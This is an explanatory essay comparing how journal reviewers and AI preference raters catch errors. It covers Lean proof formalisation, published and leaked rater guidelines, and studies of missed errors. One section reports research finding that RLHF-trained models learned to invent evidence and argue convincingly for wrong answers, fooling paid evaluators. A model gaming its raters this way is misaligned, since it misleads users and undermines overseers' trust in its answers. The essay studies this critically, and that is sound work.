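False alarms matter because a person has to assess each report. If that takes ten minutes and 6.1 per cent of reports are right, finding one real error takes about two and three-quarter hours, longer than the *BMJ*'s reviewers spent on a whole paper. If 83 per cent are right, it takes twelve minutes.

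Authors can usually dismiss a false alarm faster than anyone else, since they know what they meant. This may be the best argument for running such checks before submission, as Google did for STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Authors could submit a draft to a tool built on its Gemini model and receive comments within a day. Google reported that 97 per cent of the authors who answered its survey found the feedback helpful, and that one said it had exposed a bug that made their proof entirely incorrect. The tool also made mistakes that authors had to recognise and ignore. The survey doesn't measure what share of errors the tool detected, because an author whose proof still contains an error it missed may be just as satisfied.

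### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can check proofs more strictly with a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. Writing a proof in this form, called formalising it, means filling every gap. This used to be so laborious that few mathematicians did it for ordinary papers.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that in August 2026 a team of agents running the company's Claude model formalised a proof of the theorem in eleven days. People wrote only a one-line statement of the theorem and sometimes commented on priorities. The agents wrote the rest, building on existing libraries and adapting 106 files from earlier projects. The result has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code, and two independent checking programs accepted it. This is the developer's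 own account, but the proof is public, so others can run the checkers.

Katz and Illusie had to judge whether Wiles's explanation of each step was good enough. Lean leaves no room for such judgment, so neither an author's fame nor good writing affects whether it accepts a proof.

But a proof assistant only establishes that the proof supports the statement as written in code. People still have to check that the coded statement means what they think it means, which is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem and much harder for a paper that introduces many new definitions. The project had the same problem. Before an agent worked on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written, and Anthropic says these checks caught several false ones early.

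The agents were also following an argument that experts had studied for three decades and explained in detail. A new paper comes without those explanations, and failing to formalise it would not show that it was wrong, because the author might easily supply the missing step. The project proved some of the deep theorems behind Wiles's original papers only in the special cases that the argument needs, and it did not verify those papers line by line.

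Formalising a proof can still expose errors that generations of readers have missed. Wheeler (2024) sent a mailing list a summary of a New Scientist article about an earlier project, led by Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London, to formalise the same theorem. While translating older proofs into code, the mathematicians accidentally discovered an error in a 60-year-old proof underlying a widely used branch of mathematics, and they fixed it.

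### Instruction, time and difficulty

The clearest way to test why reviewers miss errors would be to send the *BMJ*'s papers to reviewers randomly assigned to three groups. The first would get the usual guidance, the second would have to list every serious error, and the third would get the same instruction as the second and a paid week to do it. Without such a test, the best we can do is compare different kinds of error.

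Instructions to check for errors probably matter most for simple errors. Redoing a division or recalculating a p-value takes little time and no special skill, so a reviewer who misses the tablet paper's wrong denominator most likely never tried to check it. A journal could fix this by telling someone to check the calculations, or by using software.

Telling referees to look for flaws in design and reasoning, without giving them more time, would probably achieve less. Mathematics referees know that checking correctness is part of their job, but editors think only about half of them do it well, and even careful referees take much of a paper on trust. Katz's experience suggests that experts with enough time can find errors they once missed. Training helped the *BMJ*'s reviewers only a little, and it hardly lengthened their reviews.

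Some errors are hard to find even for people who know what they are looking for and have weeks to look. One example is the paper that two mathematicians distrusted but could not refute. It would be unfair to blame an ordinary reviewer for missing such an error, and promising readers that review will catch it would be unwise.

Automated checking weakens the excuse that reviewers have no time. In 1998 a journal could reasonably say that nobody could recalculate every statistic in every manuscript, but a program can now do it in seconds. The responsibility falls more on authors and journals than on reviewers, who can't be expected to buy software or sort through its false alarms unpaid. Language models could also make it practical to look for the swapped age labels if journals required authors to submit their scripts, but they would not help much with the invented readings.

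Reviewers may still need to look for errors, even if authors have already checked their drafts with software. Suppose a program finds 60 of the 100 errors in a batch of drafts, and the authors correct them before submitting. If the journal then runs the same program, it will find few or none of the remaining 40, so the editor will learn almost nothing about them from a clean report. These will tend to be errors the program can't easily detect, and a referee who relies on the clean report has less reason to look for them.

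## What people who rate AI answers are asked to judge

Companies that develop AI chatbots also rely on people to assess written work. These preference raters read a chatbot's answers and score or compare them, and developers use the results to train or evaluate the model. Like a journal's reviewers, raters could check whether an answer is correct or just say how good it seems. Developers have published some of their instructions to raters, and journalists have obtained others, which show whether developers asked for a check or an opinion.

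### How a choice becomes a reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Raters ranked between four and nine answers to the same request, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs, so nine answers gave 36 comparisons. They used these pairs to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. If one answer scores *d* points more than another, the predicted chance that a rater would prefer it is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ), or about 73 per cent for a one-point lead and 88 per cent for two points. The researchers then had InstructGPT answer new requests and adjusted it to make high-scoring answers more likely.

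A ranking doesn't record the rater's reasons. Suppose a user asks whether the blood-pressure tablet works. One answer is clearly written and repeats the paper's claim that 50 per cent of patients reached a healthy blood pressure. Another is clumsily written and explains that the results table shows only 40 per cent. If a rater picks the first because it reads better, the reward model gets an example in which the wrong answer won. One such example has little effect, but thousands would push the chat model towards answers that are clear but wrong.

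### Truth as one consideration among several

OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about particular problems, and then ranked the answers. One of the yes-or-no questions was about made-up information in tasks such as summarizing, where a rater could compare the answer with the text the user supplied.

For the final evaluation of the model, Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to look for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and for most tasks to put truth and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. A slightly less truthful answer could be rated higher only if it was much more helpful and the subject was not a high-stakes one such as medicine. In borderline cases, raters were to consider which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

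Under these rules, raters should prefer the clumsy answer about the tablet. But they would first have to know that it was the truthful one. The instructions printed in the paper neither required nor forbade looking things up, and they included no time limit. One of their examples of a falsehood was the claim that Hillary Clinton had served time in prison, which most raters could reject without checking.

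For the training data, Ouyang and colleagues had the raters treat helpfulness to the user as the most important criterion, above truthfulness. The stricter rules applied only when OpenAI evaluated the finished model. The researchers said that putting truth first in training would have required difficult decisions, such as when the model should refuse to answer.

OpenAI selected about 40 contractors, partly by testing how well they recognised sensitive content and responded to sensitive requests. It also compared their rankings of answers with its researchers' rankings. A candidate who ranked false answers highly might have failed that comparison, but OpenAI did not separately test whether candidates could check a fact.

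The best argument for this approach is that most of the requests had no correct answer. About 46 per cent were for generated text, and another 11 per cent were for brainstorming. A typical request was for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach and makes friends with a seal. Nobody can verify such a story, so an overall opinion is the only sensible thing to ask for. But 12 per cent of the requests were open questions, many of which presumably had right and wrong answers, and raters ranked the answers to these in the same way.

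### Degrees of preference and separate scores

Other developers also asked for overall judgments. In 2022 Anthropic had people chat with a model and repeatedly choose the more helpful and honest of two replies. Its researchers thought these people did little fact-checking. In 2023 Meta asked raters for its Llama 2 models to choose the better of two replies and say how much better it was, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better". Meta learned how strong each preference was but not the reason for it, so a reply rated "significantly better" could have won because the other was wrong or because the other was badly organised.

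NVIDIA separated some of these qualities in HelpSteer, a set of rated answers it released in 2023. Raters scored each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A well-written answer with a serious mistake could therefore get 4 for coherence and 0 for correctness.

A separate score at least makes raters think about correctness. But a rater who doesn't know the subject and doesn't look it up can only guess the score from how plausible the answer seems. In 2025 NVIDIA added a set of overall preferences to the series, collected from specialists in fields such as science and programming. For a technical question, a specialist's preference may be a better guide to correctness than a layperson's correctness score.

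### Checking an answer against a quote

Two early research projects gave raters some evidence to check. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) searched the web and linked claims in its answers to quotes from the pages it found, so raters could judge the answers with the sources beside them. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar DeepMind model, GopherCite, which gave a short answer with a single quote. Raters judged the answer and the quote separately.

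The raters saw a question and two attempted answers. They first marked whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply in a conversation. Then they marked whether it was supported, which required the accompanying quote to be "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true". An answer was not supported if the rater knew it was false or needed more information to be convinced.

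An answer can pass one test and fail the other. When asked for a town on the River Aire in West Yorkshire with a rugby league team, GopherCite answered Castleford. Raters found this plausible but unsupported, because the quote mentioned the team but not the river or the county. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit that wear their seeds on the outside. The quote supported this answer, but raters marked it as implausible because it didn't explain why.

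Finally, raters chose the answer they preferred. If only one answer had passed both tests, they had to choose it. Otherwise they could decide for themselves, and the instructions suggested favouring answers that were helpful, quick to read and written in natural English.

Menick and colleagues told raters to use only the information in the rating app and to assume that Wikipedia was always correct. The app didn't show the web address of the source, because the researchers wanted raters to assess the quote by itself. Raters were verifying a narrow claim, that the quote was enough to establish the answer, and they could do this because they had all the evidence in front of them.

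The researchers also chose their raters by how well they did this task. In the first round, 100 people rated 20 comparisons that the researchers had already rated. Only 24 agreed with the researchers often enough to join the pool, which eventually grew to 113. Raters had to justify each choice in at least seven words and mention the parts of the answers that had mattered.

Half of the reward model's training objective was to predict which answer raters preferred, and the other half was to predict whether an answer was both plausible and supported. The model's 33,242 training comparisons included 5,817 that the researchers built from a fact-checking dataset, in which people had marked claims as supported or refuted by Wikipedia.

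### Supported is still not true

Menick and colleagues then tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Raters judged 59.3 per cent of its answers to be plausible and supported, but only 22.2 per cent of the same answers to be truthful and informative.

When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. It also answered that firemen burn houses containing controversial books, and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. The raters' comments suggest they knew such claims weren't literally true. Menick and colleagues partly blame the format, since a model that has to quote a source will struggle to answer that Red Bull does not give you wings if no web page contains that statement.

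These are trick questions, and the gap would probably be smaller for ordinary ones. But the same thing can happen with a serious question. If GopherCite answered that the blood-pressure tablet worked for 50 per cent of patients and quoted the published paper, a rater who followed the instructions would mark the answer as supported. The rater would be trusting the paper, which might have passed peer review without anyone redoing the division. Menick and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which a model cites one convincing study and the rater doesn't know that several others failed to replicate it.

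The project used three different rating tasks, which the table compares.

| Task | What raters judged | What they could use |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two GopherCite answers | Plausible, supported, preferred | The quote and the page title |
| Comparing GopherCite with answers from Reddit | Plausible, preferred | The answers and the names or addresses of cited pages |
| Testing for truth | Truthful, informative | Lists of trusted correct answers and typical wrong ones |

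In the comparison with Reddit, Menick and colleagues stopped asking raters about support because the evidence was now mixed into the text of the answer. They told raters not to open the cited pages and to treat convincing answers as better. Raters were therefore judging plausibility and overall preference together, although the project had earlier taken care to separate plausibility from support.

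The test for truth was different because the researchers gave raters an answer key so that raters wouldn't have to do their own research. Matching an answer to a key is easy, but nobody has written a key for most of the questions people ask a chatbot.

### Raters outside their expertise

All of these published instructions except NVIDIA's later work date from 2021 to 2023. Since then, much of what outsiders know about rating has come from leaks and from raters themselves, who may not be typical.

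In December 2024, contractors rating Google's Gemini were told to stop skipping questions they weren't qualified to judge, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which summarised a TechCrunch report. The old guidelines had told them to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. The new ones told them to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note about what they didn't know. One contractor objected that skipping had been meant to pass the task to someone better suited to it.

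Google replied that raters also gave useful feedback on style and format, which doesn't require expertise in the subject. It said the ratings helped it measure, in aggregate, how well its systems worked, but did not directly affect its algorithms. If so, a chemist who misjudged an answer about law would not have trained Gemini to repeat the mistake, though the error could still have made the model look better than it was.

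The note is a reasonable safeguard if somebody reads it, but it would make no difference if Google only averaged the ratings. Springer similarly asks journal reviewers to tell the editor when they don't feel qualified to assess the statistics, and the editor can then find a statistician.

Other raters have described similar problems. SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool* summarises interviews in The Guardian with raters who had to assess medical answers without medical training. One complained of "vague or incomplete instructions, minimal training, and unrealistic time limits". The SlashGear writer, who had also done this work, remembered having too little time to be thorough.

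A worker at GlobalLogic, the firm that supplied Gemini's raters, described receiving a prompt and two responses, choosing the response that best fitted the guidelines, and rating any violations. Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* includes this account and an earlier warning from a contractor at another firm, Appen. The contractor told the US Congress in May 2023 that the pace of the work would make Bard, Gemini's predecessor, a "faulty" and "dangerous" product.

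Asking raters to explain their scores might encourage them to check the answer, but only if they have to write about the answer itself. *I Work in Hollywood*, a rater's first-person essay, describes grading responses from 1 to 5 and being encouraged to copy justifications word for word from the scoring guidelines. A copied justification shows which rule the rater applied, but not whether they checked anything. GopherCite's raters had to write something much more specific.

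### Project Lily

In September 2026, leaked documents gave more detail about one current project. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported that OpenAI was employing hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and to rate and critique the replies. According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, the contractors summarise what the user was trying to do, then score several versions of the reply from 1 to 7.

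Raters judge whether a reply answers the question and how it is written. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to flatter users less, use fewer emojis and stop talking as if it were human. For example, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, the chatbot may say it found some information but not that it likes to do something "as a chef".

Contractors on Project Lily do not grade factual accuracy, except to flag obvious mistakes. A contractor could therefore give a high score to a polite, direct and wrong answer about the blood-pressure tablet without breaking any rule. Tom's Hardware infers that at least one other team probably checks facts. That would be a sensible division of labour, like the one at some journals, but these documents do not show how much checking any such team does or whether it covers the same answers.

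Low pay probably doesn't explain the lack of fact-checking in Project Lily, since contractors reportedly earn more than $50 an hour. But one described the work as "very rote" and said the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted themselves. A rater keeping up with changing rules about tone has less attention left for facts, even obvious ones.

OpenAI also forbids its raters to use AI on rating projects, though it could help them check answers. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* describes the rules, and contractors say that people have lost their jobs for breaking them. Contractors who review other people's ratings are not allowed to use AI even for translation.

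This ban is reasonable because OpenAI is paying for human opinions and can't learn much from answers that come from another chatbot. Hindustan Times' *Human gold standards are built, not given* describes an experiment in which crowdworkers who saw an AI's suggested answer became more confident and moved towards that answer, without working any faster. But a rater who can't ask a language model to look for errors has to find them alone, so needs more time, expertise or access to sources.

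A company's instructions show only what it asked raters to do, and some raters don't try to do it. An anonymous contractor who had worked for several AI companies admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. This single account doesn't show how common such behaviour is.

### Rubrics written by experts

Experts can help raters who lack expertise by writing down in advance what a good answer should contain. This list of criteria, usually with points attached, is called a rubric. In 2025, OpenAI published HealthBench, a test of medical answers for which 262 doctors wrote criteria covering 5,000 conversations. A language model judged which criteria each answer met. Researchers have also used rubric scores as rewards in training.

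A doctor writing a rubric for the tablet question could award points for saying that 40 per cent of patients, not 50, reached a healthy blood pressure. A grader with no knowledge of medicine could then check any number of answers for that figure. This way, someone qualified does the difficult work once, instead of every rater doing it separately.

But the doctor would have to notice the wrong denominator before writing the rubric. If they trusted the published figure, the rubric would reward answers that repeated the mistake and penalise any that corrected it. A rubric can also miss errors its author didn't expect. An answer that gave the right percentage but recommended a dangerous dose would lose no points if the rubric had no criterion about doses.

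Guidelines for raters don't necessarily address correctness, even on medical topics. Futurism describes leaked guidelines from Surge AI, a company that supplies raters to AI developers. The guidelines cover medical advice alongside hate speech, violence and sexually explicit content. They are safety guidelines, so they presumably deal more with what a chatbot is allowed to say than with whether its medical facts are right.

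### Rewards that need no rater

For some tasks, a program can check the result, so no person has to judge it. The Chinese company DeepSeek used rewards based on such checks to train its R1 model, released in January 2025. For math problems with known answers, a program compared the model's final answer with the correct one. For programming problems, it ran the model's code on a set of tests.

A check run by a program can't be swayed by confident writing, but it covers only what the program examines. A model that arrives at the correct answer of 12 through two mistakes that cancel out gets the same reward as one that worked it out correctly. Code can pass ten tests and still fail in a situation that nobody tested.

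Developers can also combine automatic checks with human judgment. In GopherCite, software could guarantee that a quote matched its source word for word, while people judged whether the quote supported the answer. This division of work is sensible because programs compare text much more reliably than people do, but deciding whether a quote supports a claim requires some understanding of both.

When Google defended its rules for Gemini's raters, it mentioned its FACTS Grounding benchmark, which measures whether a model's answers accurately reflect the documents it was given. Like GopherCite's test of support, the benchmark can't reveal that a document is wrong.

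### What is left to preference

Whether raters verify answers depends on the project. GopherCite's raters checked that a quote supported an answer but trusted the source. NVIDIA asked raters to score correctness, but they could do so without checking the answer. InstructGPT's raters judged each answer overall, with truth as one consideration, and Project Lily's contractors mostly judge helpfulness and manner. Developers can do without raters' preferences for mathematics and programming problems that a program can check.

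DeepSeek still used preference-based reward models for general requests, such as those for stories, tactful emails or advice about a difficult colleague. No program could mark the answers right or wrong. People are the right judges of them, and it makes little sense to fault people for not verifying the answers.

Factual answers are hard to judge when they come without a quote, a rubric or an answer key. A question about an obscure medicine or a point of tax law has a correct answer, but a rater may see only two confident paragraphs that contradict each other. Telling the rater to prefer the truthful one doesn't help them work out which it is. They would need permission and time to look it up, and enough knowledge to understand what they found.

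When a developer says that people reviewed its model's answers, users can't tell from that whether anyone had these things. Hindustan Times gives the example of a chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer might pass the answer because it is accurate, and another might fail it because anyone relying on it would miss the deadline. The developer could truthfully call the answer "human-reviewed" in either case.

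## How often raters of AI answers miss errors, and when that counts as failure

A rater's choice doesn't show whether they noticed an error, so researchers counting missed errors have to know which answers are wrong and ask people directly whether an answer is correct. The three best-known studies date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are weak by today's standards, so their exact figures are out of date. But work from 2025 and 2026 has found similar problems, even among specialists.

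### Confident wording

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error in 900 texts, including summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Another group gave the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they liked. Refusing a request lowered a text's score the most. Factual errors marked by the first group lowered it much less, either because the second group didn't mind them or didn't notice them.

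A second experiment suggests that people often don't notice errors. The researchers told the models to answer some requests cautiously and others "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and hid these instructions from the crowdworkers. They asked the crowdworkers to mark factual errors with the help of Wikipedia or Google, then carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The table shows how many answers the crowdworkers and the researchers each marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

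| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the answers became more assertive, the researchers found more errors and the crowdworkers found fewer. Even if every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they caught only about one in eleven of the wrong assertive answers. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style and were testing their own hypothesis, so the true gap could be smaller.

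The crowdworkers had instructions to look things up, but they probably didn't have time. They earned 60p per pair of answers, which they had to check for seven kinds of error. Median pay across the experiments was just over £13 an hour, which suggests that each pair took less than three minutes.

Raters' first impressions may also have affected their judgment. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different request. The crowdworkers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but they were also more likely to call it factually wrong, even though relevance doesn't affect whether a statement is true.

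### Evaluators paid to be right

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave their evaluators more reason to check the answers. The researchers tested small language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the kind of training OpenAI used for InstructGPT.

In one task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. They could see the passage, the model's choice and its argument for it. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on test cases they wrote.

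RLHF barely improved the models' answers, but it made the wrong ones more convincing. On the reading task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent with a task-specific reward model, and from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent with a general one. For programs, it rose from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators made the wrong decision 58.5 per cent of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random.

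The evaluators seem to have stayed careful. They used the full three minutes on the reading task before and after the models were trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained models' programs. But the trained models were better at inventing evidence and arguing consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were also harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that much of this came from bugs in the training. According to their longer post under the same title, the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the training code cut them to 482, so the model usually couldn't have known the answer. The reward models were never given the passages, so they could only reward arguments that sounded right.

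Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model with the full passages, a newer model and a prompt to reason step by step, and the model's answers became more accurate. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower, but it did not fall during training as it had originally. The cuts alone therefore can't explain the original result, which seems to depend on several details of the setup.

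In a reply printed with the post, the original researchers said that cutting long texts is common when computing power is limited. They had withheld the passages from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check long sources.

The 2024 results only weakly support the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading, at least until someone repeats the tests with the bugs fixed. But Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the tests with people, and their objections don't change how the evaluators judged the answers. Even before the models went through RLHF, evaluators who were paid for accuracy approved between 30 and 47 per cent of the wrong answers.

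### Bugs planted in code

For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI paid contractors to put subtle bugs into programs ChatGPT had written. Other contractors, from the same pool that produced ChatGPT's training data, then reviewed the programs. These reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program.

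ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a model OpenAI had trained to criticise answers, reviewed the same programs. Both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. The researchers thought this was mainly because the contractors made fewer comments, and partly because they didn't always know the software libraries involved. Some of the bugs were also hard to find, because the people planting them had been told to choose ones that an AI critic sometimes missed.

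The researchers also tested people with and without CriticGPT's help on naturally occurring bugs. People who started from its comments wrote much more thorough reviews than people working alone. They also reported more imaginary bugs and trivial complaints, though fewer than CriticGPT did by itself.

McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called "flawless", most of them unrelated to code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem in an answer, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24 per cent of these cases, the contractor found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Second raters who saw no critique gave similarly poor ratings to only 6 per cent of the "flawless" answers they reviewed.

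These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 24 per cent covers only answers CriticGPT had objected to. If it objected to half of the "flawless" answers, for example, the contractors would have downgraded 12 per cent of the total. Some contractors may also have accepted an objection too readily.

*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) later found a similar problem in summaries. It re-examined 500 summaries that earlier annotators had labelled as consistent with their source. A language model suggested possible errors, and people reviewed the suggestions and found inconsistencies in 128 of the summaries, about one in four. The earlier annotators could have found these errors by comparing each summary with its source, but nobody had pointed them to the sentences to check.

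### Fact-checkers and specialists

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested ordinary raters on a more realistic task. They asked 475 people to research whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. The raters' verdicts matched those of more reliable raters 75.1 per cent of the time.

In a later round, when the pool of raters had more practice, the figure rose to 82.7 per cent. Raters had also slowed down, from about 25 sentences an hour to an average of 13 across that round's experiments, some of which gave them AI help. The improvement may therefore be due as much to extra time as to skill.

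An AI fact-checker scored 87.7 per cent on the same sentences, but showing people its conclusions did not reliably help them. On the sentences where its confidence was lowest, raters who saw its reasoning and verdict tended to follow the verdict even when it was wrong. Raters who saw only its search results and selected quotes did better than those working alone.

Specialists also miss errors. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written reports on their own subjects. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests, and four fifths of those contained planted errors. The specialists knew that they had to pass hidden tests to receive full pay, but they judged only 60.8 per cent of the test claims correctly.

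This figure covers sound claims as well as planted errors, so the specialists caught somewhere between 51 per cent of the errors (if they got all the sound claims right) and 76 per cent (if they got all of them wrong). Both rates are much better than that of the *BMJ*'s reviewers, who found less than a third. But the specialists had to give a verdict on each claim, whereas the reviewers could pass over a sentence without comment.

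### What a missed error does to a ranking

Developers could reply that they ask most raters to say which answer they prefer, not to check for errors. This is a fair defence of the raters. A contractor on Project Lily who misses a subtle mistake hasn't failed, because the instructions leave out factual accuracy except for obvious mistakes. But this defence doesn't show that the resulting preferences are good enough to train a model on.

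Suppose a rater compares two answers about the blood-pressure tablet. One is correct but plain, and the other is wrong but polished. The rater notices the error with probability *d* and then chooses the correct answer. Otherwise, they choose the polished answer with probability *q*. The correct answer wins with probability

*d* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *q*)

With the invented values *d* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.7, the probability that the correct answer wins is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.51. If *q* is 0.8, the probability falls to 0.44, so the wrong answer wins more often. A reward model that reproduced this preference exactly would score the wrong answer about 0.24 points higher.

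The correct answer wins more than half the time only if *d*, the share of raters who catch the error, is greater than 1 − 1/(2*q*), where *q* is the share of the remaining raters who choose the more polished answer. That threshold is about 29 per cent when *q* is 0.7, 37.5 per cent when it is 0.8, and 50 per cent when it is 1.

A rater who misses every error and picks the more polished answer will still be right most of the time if the more polished answer is usually the correct one. If it is correct in 80 of 100 pairs, the rater will choose wrongly only in the other 20. But a model trained on these choices may learn to polish everything it writes, and polish would then do little to help raters tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

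Some evidence suggests that a confident tone is a poor guide for raters. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) found almost no correlation (0.064) between how assertive a model's text sounded and the model's internal certainty. Certainty isn't the same as correctness, but a rater who trusts a confident tone presumably hopes it reflects at least one of them.

### Is comparing easier than checking?

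A rater comparing two answers has an advantage over a reviewer reading one manuscript. If one answer puts the share of patients who reached a healthy blood pressure at 40 per cent and the other puts it at 50, at least one must be wrong, and the rater knows which number to look up.

The specialists in Huang and colleagues' experiment benefited from something like this. After their first attempt, they reviewed disputes in which an AI system challenged the existing verdict and gave its evidence, and they decided which of the two explanations was stronger. After four rounds, accuracy on the hidden tests had risen from 60.8 to 90.9 per cent. Some of the gain came from better evidence, because the AI systems improved from round to round, but the specialists could recognise that evidence.

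Comparison helps less when a rater can't judge the evidence. Wen and colleagues' evaluators also chose between two answers, but they had three minutes and saw an argument for only one of them. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors 20 minutes to decide which of two programs was correct, without letting them run the code. The contractors were less accurate on harder problems, and comments from an AI critic didn't significantly help.

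Showing raters arguments for both sides has also had mixed results. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told evaluators that a model was usually but not always right. In one of their two studies, arguments for both answers made evaluators more accurate when the model was wrong, but none of the methods tested had an overall advantage. Jain and colleagues showed some raters two AI explanations with opposite verdicts, and those raters did no better than raters working alone.

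Comparison also can't reveal an error that both answers share. If both wrongly give 50 per cent, the rater must choose between them on other grounds. The model then learns nothing about the mistake, though the mistake doesn't cause the worse answer to be ranked first, since both contain it.

### Do mistakes average out?

Developers collect thousands of preferences, so individual slips may not matter. If each rater independently has a 60 per cent chance of choosing the correct answer, a majority of 101 raters will choose it about 98 per cent of the time. Developers rarely ask that many people about one pair, but a reward model learns from many similar pairs, which also averages out random slips.

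Averaging has the opposite effect when most raters tend to choose the wrong answer. The table shows how often the majority would choose the correct answer in the invented example with *d* = 0.3.

| Independent raters | *q* = 0.7 | *q* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 44% |
| 101 | 58% | 11% |
| 1,001 | 74% | less than 0.01% |

Real raters fall between these cases. Jain and colleagues collected an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, and taking the majority verdict raised accuracy from 75.1 to 80.6 per cent. If five raters each had a 75.1 per cent chance of being right on every sentence, independently of the others, their majority would be right about 90 per cent of the time. The actual gain was much smaller, which suggests that many raters got the same sentences wrong.

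Raters who all trust a confident tone will agree with each other about assertive answers and miss the same errors. McAleese and colleagues warn that AI models used to critique answers could cause a similar problem by introducing consistent new biases while removing some human ones.

### When preference is the right target

When raters judge something like a story or a tactful email, there is no fact to get wrong, so missed errors don't count against them. Even for factual questions, raters can tell a developer which of two correct answers is easier to follow.

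An answer often needs to be judged both on its accuracy and on how much raters like it. When raters give only a single preference, they can favor a kind or clear answer despite a mistake. Developers could have someone check the facts first and ask raters to compare only the answers that pass. Raters could then choose the one they liked best, and missing an error would no longer count as their failure.

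Asking the same rater to check for specific errors and then give an overall score may help a little. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, people who had just looked for specific errors gave overall scores that matched those errors more closely than other people's scores did. But they could take into account only the errors they had found, and confident wording led them to miss many.
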